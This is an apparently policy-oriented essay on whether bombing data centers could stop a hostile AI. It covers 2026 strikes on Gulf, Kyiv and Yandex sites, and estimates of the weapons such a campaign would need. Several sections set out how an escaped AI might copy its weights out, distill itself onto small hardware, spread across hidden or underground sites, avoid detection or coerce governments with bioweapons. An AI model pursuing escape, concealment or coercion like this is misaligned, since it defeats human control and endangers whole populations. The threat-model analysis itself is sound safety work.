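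A hostile AI may also be much harder to deter than the government behind a rival project, which has cities, voters and an economy to lose. Shulman suggested to Patel that an AI might not care about losing individual copies, because training constantly creates and destroys them. Goals that survive this process are unlikely to include keeping any one copy alive. Such an AI could accept enormous losses if some copies survived with enough equipment to rebuild an industrial economy. Threatening its data centers would then deter it only if they were essential to its plans, which depends on how much compute it needs.

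An AI could retaliate for a strike more severely than a rival government would risk doing. Shulman pointed out that biological weapons need less heavy equipment than other weapons of mass destruction, so an AI might get them early. If it had shown that it could kill most of a country's citizens, that country's leaders might not bomb its servers. Patel objected that they should prefer losing most of the population to losing all power to the AI. Shulman replied that they would be comparing certain death now with promises that might be true, and that some would accept a demand to leave the AI alone while it built robots. This is a serious objection to strikes, but only once the AI has such a weapon and people believe that it does.

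Much of Delaney's doubt rests on the fear of war between nuclear powers. A hostile AI is an easier case in this respect, because if it has turned on its own operators, the government of the country where it runs may want the strike. That advantage disappears if the data center belongs to a foreign state that still believes the AI is useful.

### What Karnofsky and Shulman concede

The two writers who did most to explain how an AI could get around human weapons both accept part of the case for using them. In his Cold Takes essay, Karnofsky grants that the AIs in his scenario need a headquarters, because people could otherwise attack the few areas that hold most of the servers. He agrees that depending on servers would make things harder for the AIs, though this does little to reassure him. If buildings did not matter, the AIs could skip setting up a headquarters, which takes time and could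 expose them.

Shulman made a more technical concession when Patel asked whether a huge model could hide on a single gaming GPU. He answered that storing the model would be cheap but running it would be a problem, because a chip has little fast memory compared with the number of operations it can do. The leading chips of 2023 had 80 or 160 gigabytes of fast memory. A model with 80 terabytes of weights would therefore need 500 to 1,000 chips just to hold them in memory, although that cluster could then work on many tasks at once. This is part of why he thinks an AI is most vulnerable early on.

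How much this helps depends on the size of the model. A one-terabyte model would fit on 7 to 13 of the same chips, about one or two servers' worth. Shulman also expects AIs to distill themselves, which means training a smaller model to imitate a larger one. The smaller model loses some abilities, but one that only had to steer a drone would not need most of the larger model's knowledge.

The world's few chip fabs and large server farms are a real weakness for an AI until it has something like a compact industrial base of its own, able to make the tools that make more tools. An AI could eventually try to build one, but Shulman calls that an extreme technological demand, since making chips currently takes vast supply chains. He thinks the existing fabs and server farms are mainly useful to governments for regulating AI development before any AI gets out of control, and he does not conclude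 that governments should rely on bombing them.

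## What strikes on data centers destroyed in 2026, and what could run elsewhere

Since March 2026, Iran, the United States, Russia and Ukraine have all hit data centers with drones or missiles. These strikes are the best evidence available on how easily data centers break and who manages to carry on without them, although nobody was fighting an AI and most of the buildings ran ordinary services such as banking apps and television streams.

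### Iranian drones and Amazon's sites in the Gulf

In the first days of March, just after the United States and Israel began their attack on Iran, Iranian drones hit two data centers in the United Arab Emirates run by Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computers to other businesses. Another drone came down near a site in Bahrain and damaged it. AWS immediately warned that recovery would be slow, according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026). In a statement quoted by Fortune (2026), the company listed structural damage, disrupted power and, in some cases, water damage from firefighting. *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE* describes trouble with banking, payments, ride-hailing and food delivery.

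Cloud companies plan for the loss of a building. AWS divides each region it serves into availability zones (AZs), each with one or more data centers, and a customer who pays to run in two zones should stay online if one fails. These strikes damaged several sites at once, which is why the standard arrangements failed, according to *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* (Christian, 2026). AWS later admitted that the damage "exceeded what our regional and multi-AZ services are designed to withstand" (quoted in Tangermann, 2026, *Iran Drone Strikes on Amazon Data Centers Are Permanently Deleting Customer Data*).

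Iran struck in Bahrain again with drones in April, while repairs were still under way. At the end of that month, neither AWS region could support customers' applications, and AWS was still not billing for them, according to Tech Newsday's *AWS outage in Middle East to last months after drone strike damage* (2026). A missile attack on the Bahrain site followed on July 21. By early August, Iran and the United States had between them attacked at least five data centers in the Gulf region, one of them Iranian, according to *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026), a CNN report in Egypt Independent.

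On September 15 AWS gave up on restoring data that customers had kept only in one particular Emirati zone, or only in Bahrain, where the damage ran across several zones (InfoQ, *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones*, 2026). Work on the other two Emirati zones was unfinished. Most customers were running again, having moved to other AWS regions by restoring backups or copying data they could still reach, according to the company statement in Haranas (2026), *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*.

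The strikes have also slowed building in the Gulf. The Emirates had planned a five-gigawatt complex in Abu Dhabi, with OpenAI taking a fifth of it. OpenAI still had not signed a lease in mid-September, according to *The Gulf’s AI nightmare came courtesy of an Iranian drone* (2026), a news report reposted on the forum Free Republic. Emirati officials said that month that they were revising their AI data center plans. Insurance has become much more expensive, and some insurers will not cover the risk. In October Iran's security chief threatened data centers and the undersea cables that serve them if fighting resumed, according to the Council on Foreign Relations article. Gulf governments still have the money and want the industry, so construction will most likely be delayed and cost more, and there may be less of it.

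### Russian strikes in Kyiv

Russia began hitting Ukrainian data centers in mid-September. Drone strikes on September 23 disrupted internet access for about 100,000 households in and around Kyiv. One provider, Utels, had its core equipment in a building that lost power, but it reconnected most customers in about two hours. Another, Pautina, temporarily lost nearly half its network (Antoniuk, 2026, *Kyiv internet providers report major outages after Russian attacks damage data centers*).

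On September 25 Russian forces damaged a data center that the telecom company Datagroup ran in a Kyiv office building. Datagroup said that all its services kept running from backup sites. The next day a strike forced a data center belonging to another company, Cosmonova, to shut down, and several television channels went off the air. Meduza's *Russia keeps attacking Ukrainian data centers, calling it a ‘mandatory digital detox’* (2026) reports both strikes and Russia's justification that the sites process intelligence for the Ukrainian military.

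Some sites will never reopen. Russian forces destroyed the data center of the hosting company dline.ua, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Photos show aftermath after Russia destroys another data center in Kyiv* (2026). Omega Telecom closed its damaged site in early October and moved to a backup, as The New Voice of Ukraine's *Kyiv Omega Telecom data center shut by Russian strikes* (2026) reports. Overnight on October 19, a ballistic missile hit Datagroup again, this time destroying all the equipment at one data center and damaging the building beyond repair. No employees were hurt, and Datagroup kept serving clients from backup sites. The New Voice of Ukraine's *Overnight Russian missile strike destroys major telecom data center* (2026) lists ten earlier hits on digital infrastructure in Kyiv.

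### Three Yandex sites in four days

Ukraine described its own strikes as a response. Overnight on October 8, its drones started a fire at Yandex's data center in Sasovo, southeast of Moscow, and the whole site shut down, according to Meduza's *Ukraine hit a data center operated by the Russian tech giant Yandex*. Drones hit a second site, in Kaluga, on October 9. Fire Point, which made those drones, said they disabled several modules of a data center designed for 63 megawatts, according to Xinhua's *Ukraine says it struck Russian data center, military-linked facilities* (2026). On October 11, drones shut down a third site, in the Vladimir region.

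Three days later, Ukrainian drones hit a data center that KSL's *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's top data center in attack on AI ambitions* calls the biggest in the country. This was probably the Sberbank site that the Council on Foreign Relations article mentions. Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, was still building it, so the strike didn't interrupt any services in use.

During the Yandex outages, Russians could not order taxis, make payments or read their email, and people in Kazakhstan, Serbia and several other countries had trouble too. A service that diabetics use to monitor their glucose also failed. Meduza's *Ukraine knocked out key Yandex data centers* (2026) also cites cybersecurity experts who saw Russian bot traffic fall to 49 percent of its usual level, though the claim that the strikes had reduced Russian bot activity was soon disputed.

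The strikes disabled more of Yandex's capacity than it had practised losing. In regular drills, it shut down one of its six data centers and shifted the work to the other five, according to BBC reporting in Meduza's *Ukrainian drone strikes have plunged Russia’s internet into crisis*. After the third strike its cloud service went into emergency mode, which an analyst took to mean that it had run out of spare capacity. If, for simplicity, we assume that all six sites were equal, they could have carried at most five sites' worth of work and still passed the drill. Two sites stopped, and if Kaluga also lost half its modules, three and a half sites remained to do the work of five, so about 30 percent of it could not have run.

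Yandex's services took weeks to recover, and its buildings will take longer. The company had restored the key functions of every service by October 29, according to Vedomosti's *«Яндекс» после атак на дата-центры восстановил ключевые функции всех сервисов* (2026). The same day, it withdrew its 2026 financial forecast, according to The Moscow Times' *Yandex Suspends 2026 Guidance After Data Centers Come Under Fire* (2026). Replacement equipment may take up to six months to arrive, according to Radio Svoboda's *Восстановление дата-центров "Яндекса" после атак займёт месяцы*.

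Nearly all the data survived. By November 10, Yandex's cloud customers had 97.16 percent of their data back. The remaining 2.84 percent was lost because the equipment was too badly damaged and those customers had no backups on the platform, according to Meduza's *Yandex admits it cannot restore nearly 3% of customer data* (2026). By December 2, the company had restored access to 99.99 percent of the files in its consumer storage service, according to Vedomosti's *«Яндекс» рассказал, как проходило восстановление после атак ВСУ на ЦОДы* (2026).

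### Backups and spare machines

These cases support the view that data centers are easy targets. Drones are among the cheapest weapons that can fly hundreds of kilometres, and they put whole buildings out of use for months. But the sites were small by AI standards. Kaluga's 63 megawatts is about a sixteenth of the capacity of a one-gigawatt site, and even there the drones disabled only some of the modules.

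The cases also support the doubters, because a service with a copy elsewhere often kept running. Datagroup lost a building completely, and its clients stayed online. But a company needed enough machines as well as a copy of its data. Yandex had most of its data but too few machines, and took three weeks to restore its main functions.

A hostile AI would also need both things. It might prepare better than Yandex did, since it could expect an attack. But Amazon wanted its customers to recover and had machines in other regions to rent to them, while people fighting an AI would try to keep it off every machine they controlled. The AI would also be looking for chips in a tight market. Justin Copie, who runs an AWS partner company, told Haranas that people don't realize how scarce computing capacity for AI already is.

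### Storing an AI and running one

Copying the weights is the easy part. A one-terabyte file takes a little over two hours to send over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. The 80-terabyte model in Shulman's example would take about 18 hours at ten gigabits per second. The company that owns the AI could make the theft slower and easier to notice by limiting outgoing traffic, but it probably keeps backups in several places anyway. So a strike on three campuses would be unlikely to destroy every copy, even if the AI had never tried to escape.

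Running the model is harder because the chips must read the weights so often. A language model produces one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and in the simplest design it uses all its weights for each token. Reading the 80 terabytes of weights in Shulman's model from a fast drive, at ten gigabytes a second, would take 8,000 seconds, so the model would produce one token about every two hours. The fast memory on a leading AI chip delivers data hundreds of times faster. This is why Shulman divided the size of the model by the memory on each chip, 80 gigabytes, to get 1,000 chips.

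Many newer models use only a few percent of their weights for each token, which would make running them from a drive less impractical. They still run best with all their weights in fast memory, because the weights in use change from token to token.

Both numbers in Shulman's division have changed since 2023. Nvidia's leading chips of 2025 and 2026 carry 288 gigabytes of fast memory. The big American companies don't publish the sizes of their models, but the Chinese company Moonshot released a model with a trillion weights in 2025. Engineers now often store each weight in half a byte with little loss of quality. The table shows the minimum number of chips needed to hold models of several sizes.

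| Model | Size of the weights | Chips with 80 GB | Chips with 288 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shulman's example | 80 TB | 1,000 | 278 |
| 10 trillion weights, one byte each | 10 TB | 125 | 35 |
| 1 trillion weights, one byte each | 1 TB | 13 | 4 |
| 1 trillion weights, half a byte each | 0.5 TB | 7 | 2 |
| 30 billion weights, half a byte each | 15 GB | 1 | 1 |

These figures are minimums, because a working model also needs memory for the material it is processing and generating, which can take as much room as the weights when it runs many tasks at once. Even so, memory no longer keeps a very large AI out of small buildings, as it did in 2023. Nvidia sells its chips in racks of 72 that work almost as a single machine. Four of those racks would hold Shulman's enormous model and draw a little over half a megawatt. A trillion-weight model fits in one ordinary eight-chip server, with space to spare.

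The model in the last row of the table is small enough to run on a good gaming card, which answers Patel's question to Shulman about hiding on a single one. An AI could fit there by distilling itself into a smaller model. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek published results from distilling its R1 model, which has 671 billion weights. R1 solved about 80 percent of the problems from a hard American high-school mathematics contest. A distilled model with 32 billion weights, about a twentieth of the size, solved 73 percent, and one with 1.5 billion solved 29 percent.

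The middle result looks alarmingly good, but contest problems are short. A campaign of hacking and persuasion takes many steps, and mistakes accumulate. A model that gets each step right 99.9 percent of the time completes 100 steps without an error about 90 percent of the time, compared with about 37 percent for a model that gets each step right 99 percent of the time. Real agents correct some of their mistakes, so the drop would be less steep. A small model could also handle routine work and send the hard parts to a large one somewhere else, as long as the large one was still running.

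### How much compute lies outside the largest campuses

No public register lists the world's AI chips, so any estimate of the share outside the largest campuses is rough. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks chip sales, put the world's total in early 2026 at the equivalent of more than 15 million H100s (the H100 was Nvidia's leading chip in 2023). The total has been growing fast, and 30 million is a reasonable guess for the end of the year. If the 30 largest campuses average half a gigawatt each, and a gigawatt of recent equipment does the work of about a million H100s, those campuses would hold the equivalent of 15 million, or half of the total. If one of these inputs is wrong by a factor of two, the share outside could be as high as three quarters or close to zero.

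Hendrycks and his coauthors could still be right that most AI compute is in large data centers, because much of the other half is in buildings of 20 to 100 megawatts, which are large by ordinary standards and have known owners.

Karnofsky's lower figure for the compute needed to run a copy works out to three copies per H100. A copy here means one worker's worth of thinking, and a single set of chips holding the weights can run many copies at once.

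| Compute the AI can use | H100-equivalents | Copies |
|---|---|---|
| All the AI compute in the world | 30 million | 90 million |
| Everything outside the 30 largest campuses | 15 million | 45 million |
| One percent of the world total | 300,000 | 900,000 |
| One commercial building (2.3 megawatts) | 3,300 | 10,000 |

On Karnofsky's central estimate of the running cost, every number in the last column is ten times smaller.

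If half of the compute does lie outside the 30 largest campuses, destroying all of them would only halve the number of copies that could exist. But a hidden AI would not have all of the remaining half, because businesses already use those chips and would notice if their work stopped. One percent of the world total is a more realistic amount for an AI to rent, steal or disguise, and even that seems generous. An AI that fell from 15 million chips on known campuses to 300,000 hidden ones would lose 98 percent of its copies. The remaining 900,000, or 90,000 on the less favorable estimate, would still be a large skilled workforce.

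An AI spread across hidden sites need not lose much speed. If each site can hold the whole model, every copy runs as fast as before, and the copies can coordinate by sending each other text, which takes very little bandwidth. The AI slows down when no site is big enough to hold the model. Suppose it splits the model among 20 small machines in different cities, each token passes through all of them in turn, and each hop over the internet takes a twentieth of a second. The hops alone add a second per token, so a thousand-word answer, which needs about 1,300 tokens, would take more than 20 minutes. A data center producing 30 tokens a second would finish it in about 45 seconds. The AI could keep its machines busy by working on many answers at once, but it would still react slowly.

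The strikes would probably do the most damage to the AI's ability to improve. Ordinary internet connections are far too slow for the traffic between chips in a large training run. Researchers have trained modest models across several continents by exchanging results less often, so slow connections don't rule out training entirely. But an AI on scattered servers would find it hard to train a successor much better than itself, while people with intact campuses could keep training their own models. People would lose that advantage if they had bombed all the campuses, including their own.

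### Power, heat and purchases

A building with 3,300 H100s draws about as much electricity as 1,900 American homes, day and night. An office or a workshop uses much less at three in the morning, so the local power company could spot such a building from its own meters. An AI would need about 90 of these buildings to hide one percent of the world's AI compute, or fewer with newer chips that do more work per watt.

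Heat can also give a site away. In May 2021, police in the West Midlands of England raided an industrial unit they suspected was a cannabis farm, partly because a police drone had detected a lot of heat coming from it. They instead found about a hundred computers mining bitcoin on stolen electricity. A hidden AI could be found the same way, unless it ran somewhere people expect heat and heavy electricity use, such as a foundry or an existing data center.

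Buying the chips would leave records too. At around $30,000 each, 3,300 H100s cost about $100 million, and only a few companies make or sell them in quantity. But ordinary criminal networks have found ways around such obstacles. Analysts at the Center for a New American Security estimated that between ten thousand and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, despite American export controls. An AI with money and human accomplices might do the same. The licensing system that Hendrycks and his coauthors want would make that harder, but it would do little about chips already sold.

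Finding one hidden site would be much easier than finding them all. Suppose investigators have a 2 percent chance each month of discovering any given site, and finding one gives no clue to the others. With 90 sites, they would have an 84 percent chance of finding at least one in the first month, since 0.98 to the 90th power is about 0.16. But after a year, about 70 sites would still be running. The 2 percent figure is invented, and a lease or bank transfer at one site might lead investigators to several more. Still, governments would probably learn that a hidden AI existed long before they could destroy it.

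An AI that rented machines in ordinary data centers would avoid most of these risks, because the power, heat and chips would all have an innocent explanation. To find it, someone would have to look at what the servers were doing. But once it was found, the owner could switch those servers off, so there would be little reason to bomb a building that also stored other customers' data, such as hospital records.

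### Underground, or under a government's protection

Hendrycks and his coauthors foresee enormous cost and delay in burying one of the world's largest data centers. A small one is much easier to bury. The Lefdal Mine Datacenter in Norway already operates in a former olivine mine and cools its machines with water from a fjord.

Cooling explains most of the difference. Water that warms by ten degrees Celsius carries away about 42 kilojoules per litre. A 2.3-megawatt site therefore needs about 55 litres of water a second, which a few industrial pumps can supply. A one-gigawatt site needs about 24,000 litres a second, as much as a small river. An AI could plausibly run ten thousand copies of itself in a disused mine without attracting attention, but very few places would be suitable for hundreds of millions of copies.

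Rock protects the chips in an underground data center, but the site still needs power and a way to release heat. An air force that could not reach the servers might still stop them by cutting the site off from the grid or wrecking its cooling plant on the surface. Unlike the equipment Datagroup lost in October, the servers would be undamaged, and the AI could use them again as soon as somebody repaired the connections. Attackers would have to keep returning or send soldiers to occupy the site. A small reactor or a large store of fuel underground would remove the need for the grid, but the site would still have to release heat.

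A protecting government could supply the AI with electricity without questioning its use, buy chips through state companies, and forbid inspections of the building. It could also surround the site with air defenses and treat an attack as an act of war. How much this helped the AI would depend on the government, because AI chips are spread very unevenly among countries. Russia's Yandex trained its models on three supercomputers that used American chips from 2020, and by one university's estimate Russia was already three to five years behind the leaders in AI. Such a state could shelter the weights and some working copies, but not a workforce of hundreds of millions of copies. The United States or China could host far more.

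This kind of protection might not work. Iran bombed data centers in the Emirates and Bahrain even though both countries were partners of the United States. The protector could also change its mind. An AI in a state bunker would depend on officials who control its power supply and might give the AI up in a deal, so it would have good reason to make itself indispensable to them or to get robots that could run the bunker without them.

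## How many weapons a campaign would need and how long the damage would last

Iran, Russia and Ukraine each hit a handful of data centers in 2026. A campaign against most of a hostile AI's compute might have to hit hundreds of sites within days and then stop anyone from reopening them. A short calculation gives a rough estimate of how many weapons this would take. Because its inputs are guesses, the total is less important than how much it changes when an input changes.

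### Weapons per aimpoint

To succeed, a weapon has to arrive, hit its aimpoint and do enough damage to stop whatever is running there. Suppose 80 percent of missiles arrive without breaking down or being shot down, 90 percent of those hit, and 83 percent of the hits do enough damage. The chance that one weapon succeeds, p, is then 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.83, or about 0.6.

A single weapon then fails with a chance of 0.4. The chance that two both fail is 0.16, and for three it is 0.064. In general, n weapons all fail with a chance of (1 − p)ⁿ. If commanders want a chance P of success at each aimpoint, they need enough weapons to bring that figure down to 1 − P, which gives

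n = ln(1 − P) / ln(1 − p), rounded up,

where ln is the natural logarithm. With P at 0.9 and p at 0.6, the formula gives 2.51, so they need three weapons.

If a hostile AI were running in 300 data centers with ten aimpoints each, there would be 3,000 aimpoints. At three weapons per aimpoint, a campaign would need 9,000 weapons.

Much of that would go to waste, because the first weapon alone would have been enough at 60 percent of the aimpoints. Attackers who check the damage before firing again need far fewer weapons. They send 3,000 in the first wave and find about 1,200 aimpoints still working. They send 1,200 more, find 480 still working, and send 480. The total is 4,680 weapons, or 1.56 per aimpoint, and about 190 aimpoints are expected to survive, the same as before.

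Checking takes hours or days, however, and an AI could use the time to copy itself elsewhere. Somebody must also judge correctly whether a damaged hall still works. Infrared sensors might help, but a hall that has gone cold may only have lost power.

Using three weapons per aimpoint, enough for a 90 percent chance of disabling each one, would still leave something running at nearly half the sites. The exact chance per aimpoint is 93.6 percent, so the chance that all ten aimpoints at a site fail is 0.936 to the tenth power, or about 52 percent. To have a 90 percent chance of stopping everything at a given site, attackers would need five weapons per aimpoint, or 15,000 in all. If they checked after each shot and fired again only if needed, up to a limit of five, they would need only about 4,950, because few aimpoints would require a fourth or fifth.

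The table shows how the answer changes with the inputs. P is 0.9 throughout.

| Hypothetical case | Sites | Aimpoints per site | p | Weapons per aimpoint | Total, all at once | Expected total with checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 300 | 10 | 0.6 | 3 | 9,000 | 4,680 |
| Weaker defenses | 300 | 10 | 0.8 | 2 | 6,000 | 3,600 |
| Much stronger defenses | 300 | 10 | 0.15 | 15 | 45,000 | 18,300 |
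| More sites | 1,000 | 10 | 0.6 | 3 | 30,000 | 15,600 |
| Fewer aimpoints | 300 | 3 | 0.6 | 3 | 2,700 | 1,400 |
| Only the 30 largest campuses | 30 | 40 | 0.6 | 3 | 3,600 | 1,870 |
| An exposed AI on three campuses | 3 | 40 | 0.6 | 3 | 360 | 190 |

The number of weapons needed depends most on the number of sites. Attacking an exposed AI on three campuses would take a few hundred weapons, which several countries could manage. No country could manage the 300,000 needed to hit all of the world's roughly ten thousand data centers. The number of aimpoints at each site depends on what the attackers want. A few hits on power and cooling may be enough to stop a site for a while, but wrecking every hall takes many more.

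The formula assumes that each weapon succeeds or fails independently of the others, which is often false. If one aimpoint in ten is the wrong building, no number of missiles will raise the chance of success above 90 percent, and interference with guidance could make a whole salvo miss. More broadly, *A Digitized, Efficient Model of War* (Barrett-Taylor and Wilde, 2025) criticizes a style of warfare that is "ultimately premised on being entirely calculable", in which armed forces count the targets they have destroyed and lose sight of what the destruction was for. This calculation could be misused in the same way, because it estimates how many weapons would wreck 300 sites but not whether wrecking them would stop an AI, which could still be running at another site.

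### What air defenses do to the numbers

The war in Ukraine provides the best recent data on how far air defenses can lower p. Russia launched 5,131 Shahed-type drones (cheap propeller-driven attack drones of Iranian design) in December 2025, 3,065 of them armed and the rest decoys, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine*. The German foundation Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung reports that Ukraine stopped 81 percent of drones that month and 987 got through. If decoys and armed drones got through equally often, about 590 armed drones did. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, found a similar hit rate of close to 20 percent for October in *Russia's Intense Air Campaign in October*.

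The rate can also change quickly. According to CSIS's *From Shahed to Geran*, Ukraine's interception rate rose from 77 percent in February 2024 to 97 percent that May. If every drone that got through hit its aimpoint and did enough damage, an attacker who wanted a 90 percent chance of success would have needed nine drones per aimpoint in February and 76 in May. Russia then fitted better antennas and launched far more drones at once, which brought the interception rate down to about 80 percent by late 2025.

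Large salvos help because defenders run out of interceptors. John (2026), in *America's missile stockpiles will take years to rebuild after Iran*, reports a CSIS estimate that by November 2026 about two-thirds of the prewar American stock of Patriot interceptors had been used against Iranian ballistic missiles. So p tends to rise as a campaign goes on, unless the defender can make interceptors faster than the attacker makes missiles.

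Most large AI campuses are in the United States and China. If an AI turned hostile in either country and its government wanted to bomb the campus, nobody would be defending the site, and p could be well above 0.6. The high figures in the table apply when a state protects the AI or when the AI has weapons.

### Missiles in stock and missiles on order

The war with Iran shows how fast a large air force can hit targets and use up its best missiles. American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the 39 days before the April ceasefire, according to CSIS's *Last Rounds?*. At that pace, about 333 a day, they could hit each of 3,000 aimpoints once in nine days.

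Stocks of long-range missiles are smaller than that pace might suggest. Small Wars Journal's *Part 2: The U.S. Munitions Problem* (2026) collects the CSIS estimates for three of them:

| Missile | Launched from | Stock before the war | Fired before the ceasefire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomahawk | Ships and submarines | 3,100+ | 1,000+ |
| JASSM | Aircraft | 4,400 | 1,100+ |
| PrSM | Ground launchers | 90 | 40–70 |

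Before the war in Iran, the United States had about 7,600 of these missiles, fewer than the 9,000 in the starting case. By the ceasefire it had roughly 5,400. A campaign with damage checks would use 4,680, nearly nine-tenths of what was left, at a cost of about $12 billion. That would leave very little for a war with China, for which American stocks were too small even before the war. Allies own some of the same missiles, and China has thousands of its own, so a coalition would have more missiles available.

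Bombs can do the same damage for much less money. CSIS puts the price of a JASSM missile at $2.6 million and that of a bomb with a satellite guidance kit at less than $100,000. Both deliver 1,000 pounds accurately, and the United States has plenty of the bombs. But the aircraft has to fly fairly close to the target to drop one, which is dangerous while the air defenses still work. In Iran, American forces relied heavily on long-range missiles in the first few days, then switched mostly to bombs and other short-range weapons as they destroyed the defenses.

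The same approach would make the hypothetical campaign look much more feasible. If a fifth of the 3,000 aimpoints are too distant or too well defended for aircraft, those 600 would take 1,800 missiles at three each. If p for bombs is 0.8 once the defenses are gone, the other 2,400 aimpoints would take two bombs each, or 4,800 in all. The United States recently fired more missiles than this campaign would need, about 2,100 long-range missiles at Iran in 39 days. But Iran is one country, and American forces had bases and ships nearby. If the 300 sites were in thirty countries, aircraft would need bases near all of them and would have to fight their way into any country that refused them permission to fly there.

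The United States could not replace its best missiles quickly. It bought an average of 86 Tomahawks a year over the past decade, and recent output has been below 200 a year, according to CSIS's *Rebuilding U.S. Missile Inventory*. Raytheon, the manufacturer, is aiming for more than 1,000 a year. Even so, the Tomahawks in the 2027 budget request are not due to start arriving until March 2030, and CSIS doesn't expect the United States to replace those it fired at Iran until late that year. JASSM stocks will recover much sooner, probably within a year of the ceasefire, because the Air Force has bought nearly 500 a year for a decade.

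CSIS's *Six Reasons Why the United States Is Low on Munitions* describes how the shortage developed. After the Cold War, American planners prepared for short regional wars, and the number of main aerospace and defense contractors fell from 51 to 5. The remaining companies organized for efficient peacetime production, with little spare capacity. Missiles also tend to lose funding to ships and aircraft, which are visible for thirty years while missiles sit in bunkers. *Munition Inventories* (Park 2026) still described a few American stocks as critically short in November 2026. John reports that in the same month the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the Pentagon has no overarching plan connecting munitions production to what its forces need.

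CSIS's *How Quickly Can the DOD Rebuild and Recast the Munitions Industrial Base?* gives manufacturing lead times of 25 to 51 months for expensive missiles, so a war against a hostile AI that began in 2027 would depend on those already in storage. Cheaper missiles should arrive sooner. The Air Force wants more than 27,000 low-cost cruise missiles over five years, including 1,000 in 2027 and over 5,000 in 2028, and a separate program is meant to deliver about 10,000 ground-launched ones by the beginning of 2030. If Congress pays for these and the factories deliver, 9,000 weapons will be much easier to supply by the end of the decade than they are now.

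Some of the cheap weapons would be poor substitutes, though. The United States has a copy of the Shahed called LUCAS, which flies about 800 kilometres and costs $35,000 to $55,000. Its warhead weighs 40 pounds, a twenty-fifth as much as a JASSM's. One LUCAS may be enough to disable a cooling unit, but disabling a large server hall would probably take many.

For years, Russia has had to fire missiles at about the rate it makes them. Shumlianskyi (2026) reports in *How many more missiles does Russia have* that Russia fired at least 1,858 missiles at Ukraine between January 1 and August 27, 2026, or about eight a day. At that rate, 4,680 missiles would last 20 months. In July, Russian factories made 65 Iskander-M ballistic missiles and 87 Kh-101 cruise missiles. Russia uses the Kh-101s about as fast as it makes them and has no more than 100 in reserve. Shumlianskyi concludes that Russia is unlikely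 to run out of missiles but would struggle to sustain a much larger campaign.

Russia has far more drones. Ukrainian intelligence data suggest that its output could rise from 142 long-range drones a day in January 2026 to 455 in December, according to UNITED24 Media's *Russia Could Soon Produce 500 Shahed and Jet Drones Daily*. A little over half would be strike drones. At the December rate, Russia would make 9,000 strike drones in about five weeks. If only a fifth got through, that would be 1,800 drones.

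### Artillery shells

Shells exist in far larger numbers than these. Russia produced about 7 million shells, mortar rounds and rockets in 2025, according to the Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service's *Russia expands large-calibre ammunition production and stockpiles for potential future conflicts*. That is about 19,000 a day, twice the number of weapons in the starting case. Russian forces fire 10,000 to 15,000 a day, and an older 152 mm shell costs Russia less than €1,050.

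Western countries make fewer shells. US capacity for 155 mm shells was 36,000 a month in March 2026, up from about 14,000 but far below the goal of 100,000, according to Breaking Defense's *Army well short of 155mm ammo production goal* (2026). A $469 million plant in Texas that was supposed to contribute 30,000 a month had not yet made one usable shell body. Modern War Institute's *The Industrial Window of War* reports that the European Union passed a law in 2023 to raise output to about two million shells a year by late 2025.

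Even American shell production would be enough against an exposed AI if guns could get within range. If an unguided shell has only a 5 percent chance of doing the required damage, the formula gives 45 shells per aimpoint, or 5,400 for the three campuses in the table. The United States makes that many in less than five days.

The difficulty with artillery is its short range. A gun that reaches 30 kilometres covers about 2,800 square kilometres around it, while a Tomahawk missile that reaches 1,600 kilometres covers about 8 million. To shell a data center in another country, an army would have to invade first or already hold a border within range. It could easily shell one in its own country but would seldom need to, because troops that close could usually switch off the power.

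### How long repairs take

How long a data center takes to repair depends mostly on which parts were damaged. Electricians can often replace a cable or a small transformer in days. Replacing cooling equipment takes weeks or months, depending on whether a supplier has the parts in stock. A badly damaged server hall can take more than six months to repair, as some of Amazon's in the Gulf did.

Building a large data center from scratch usually takes one to three years, but a determined company can be much faster. In 2024, Elon Musk's company xAI installed 100,000 Nvidia chips in a disused factory in Memphis in 122 days. It already had the building and could buy the chips. An AI whose data centers had been destroyed might find another building fairly quickly, but it would then have to get chips and a grid connection.

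Large transformers are much slower to replace. They weigh 100 to 400 tons, manufacturers build most of them to order, and few factories can make the biggest. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie put the average wait at about two and a half years in 2025. Large gas turbines, which some new campuses use to avoid waiting for a grid connection, also have waiting lists of several years.

A chip fab takes longest to rebuild. TSMC started building its first Arizona fab in 2021 and began volume production there in late 2024. Replacing a destroyed fab might take longer, because the lithography machines come from ASML, which ships only about fifty of its most advanced type a year worldwide. Even minor damage is slow to repair because the rooms must be kept so clean. In March 2021, a fire at a fab in Naka, Japan, burned about 5 percent of one clean room, and the owner, Renesas, needed three months to return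 to full production.

### Ball bearings and oil in wartime Germany

The largest study of how industry recovers from bombing is the United States Strategic Bombing Survey, an official inquiry that went through German factory records in 1945. Two of its cases had very different results.

About half of Germany's ball bearings came from plants around the town of Schweinfurt, and almost every military machine needed them. American bombers attacked on August 17, 1943, and in September the town's output was only 35 percent of its earlier level. They returned on October 14 and did severe damage again, but lost 62 of 228 aircraft. They could not sustain such losses, so they did not attack the town again for four months.

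During that time, a German official with sweeping powers requisitioned men and materials and spread production among other sites. Many machine tools still worked because the raids had damaged roofs and walls more than the tools. Designers found ways to use fewer bearings, and manufacturers drew on their stocks. Output was back to its old level by autumn 1944, and the Survey found no evidence that the raids had measurably affected essential war production.

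Attacks on oil, by contrast, cut production sharply. Germany depended on a few large plants that made synthetic fuel from coal, and the main American campaign against them began in May 1944. Their monthly output fell from an average of 316,000 tons before the attacks to 107,000 tons in June and 17,000 in September. Their output of aviation fuel dropped from 175,000 tons in April to 5,000 in September, which left the German air force short of fuel for flying and training.

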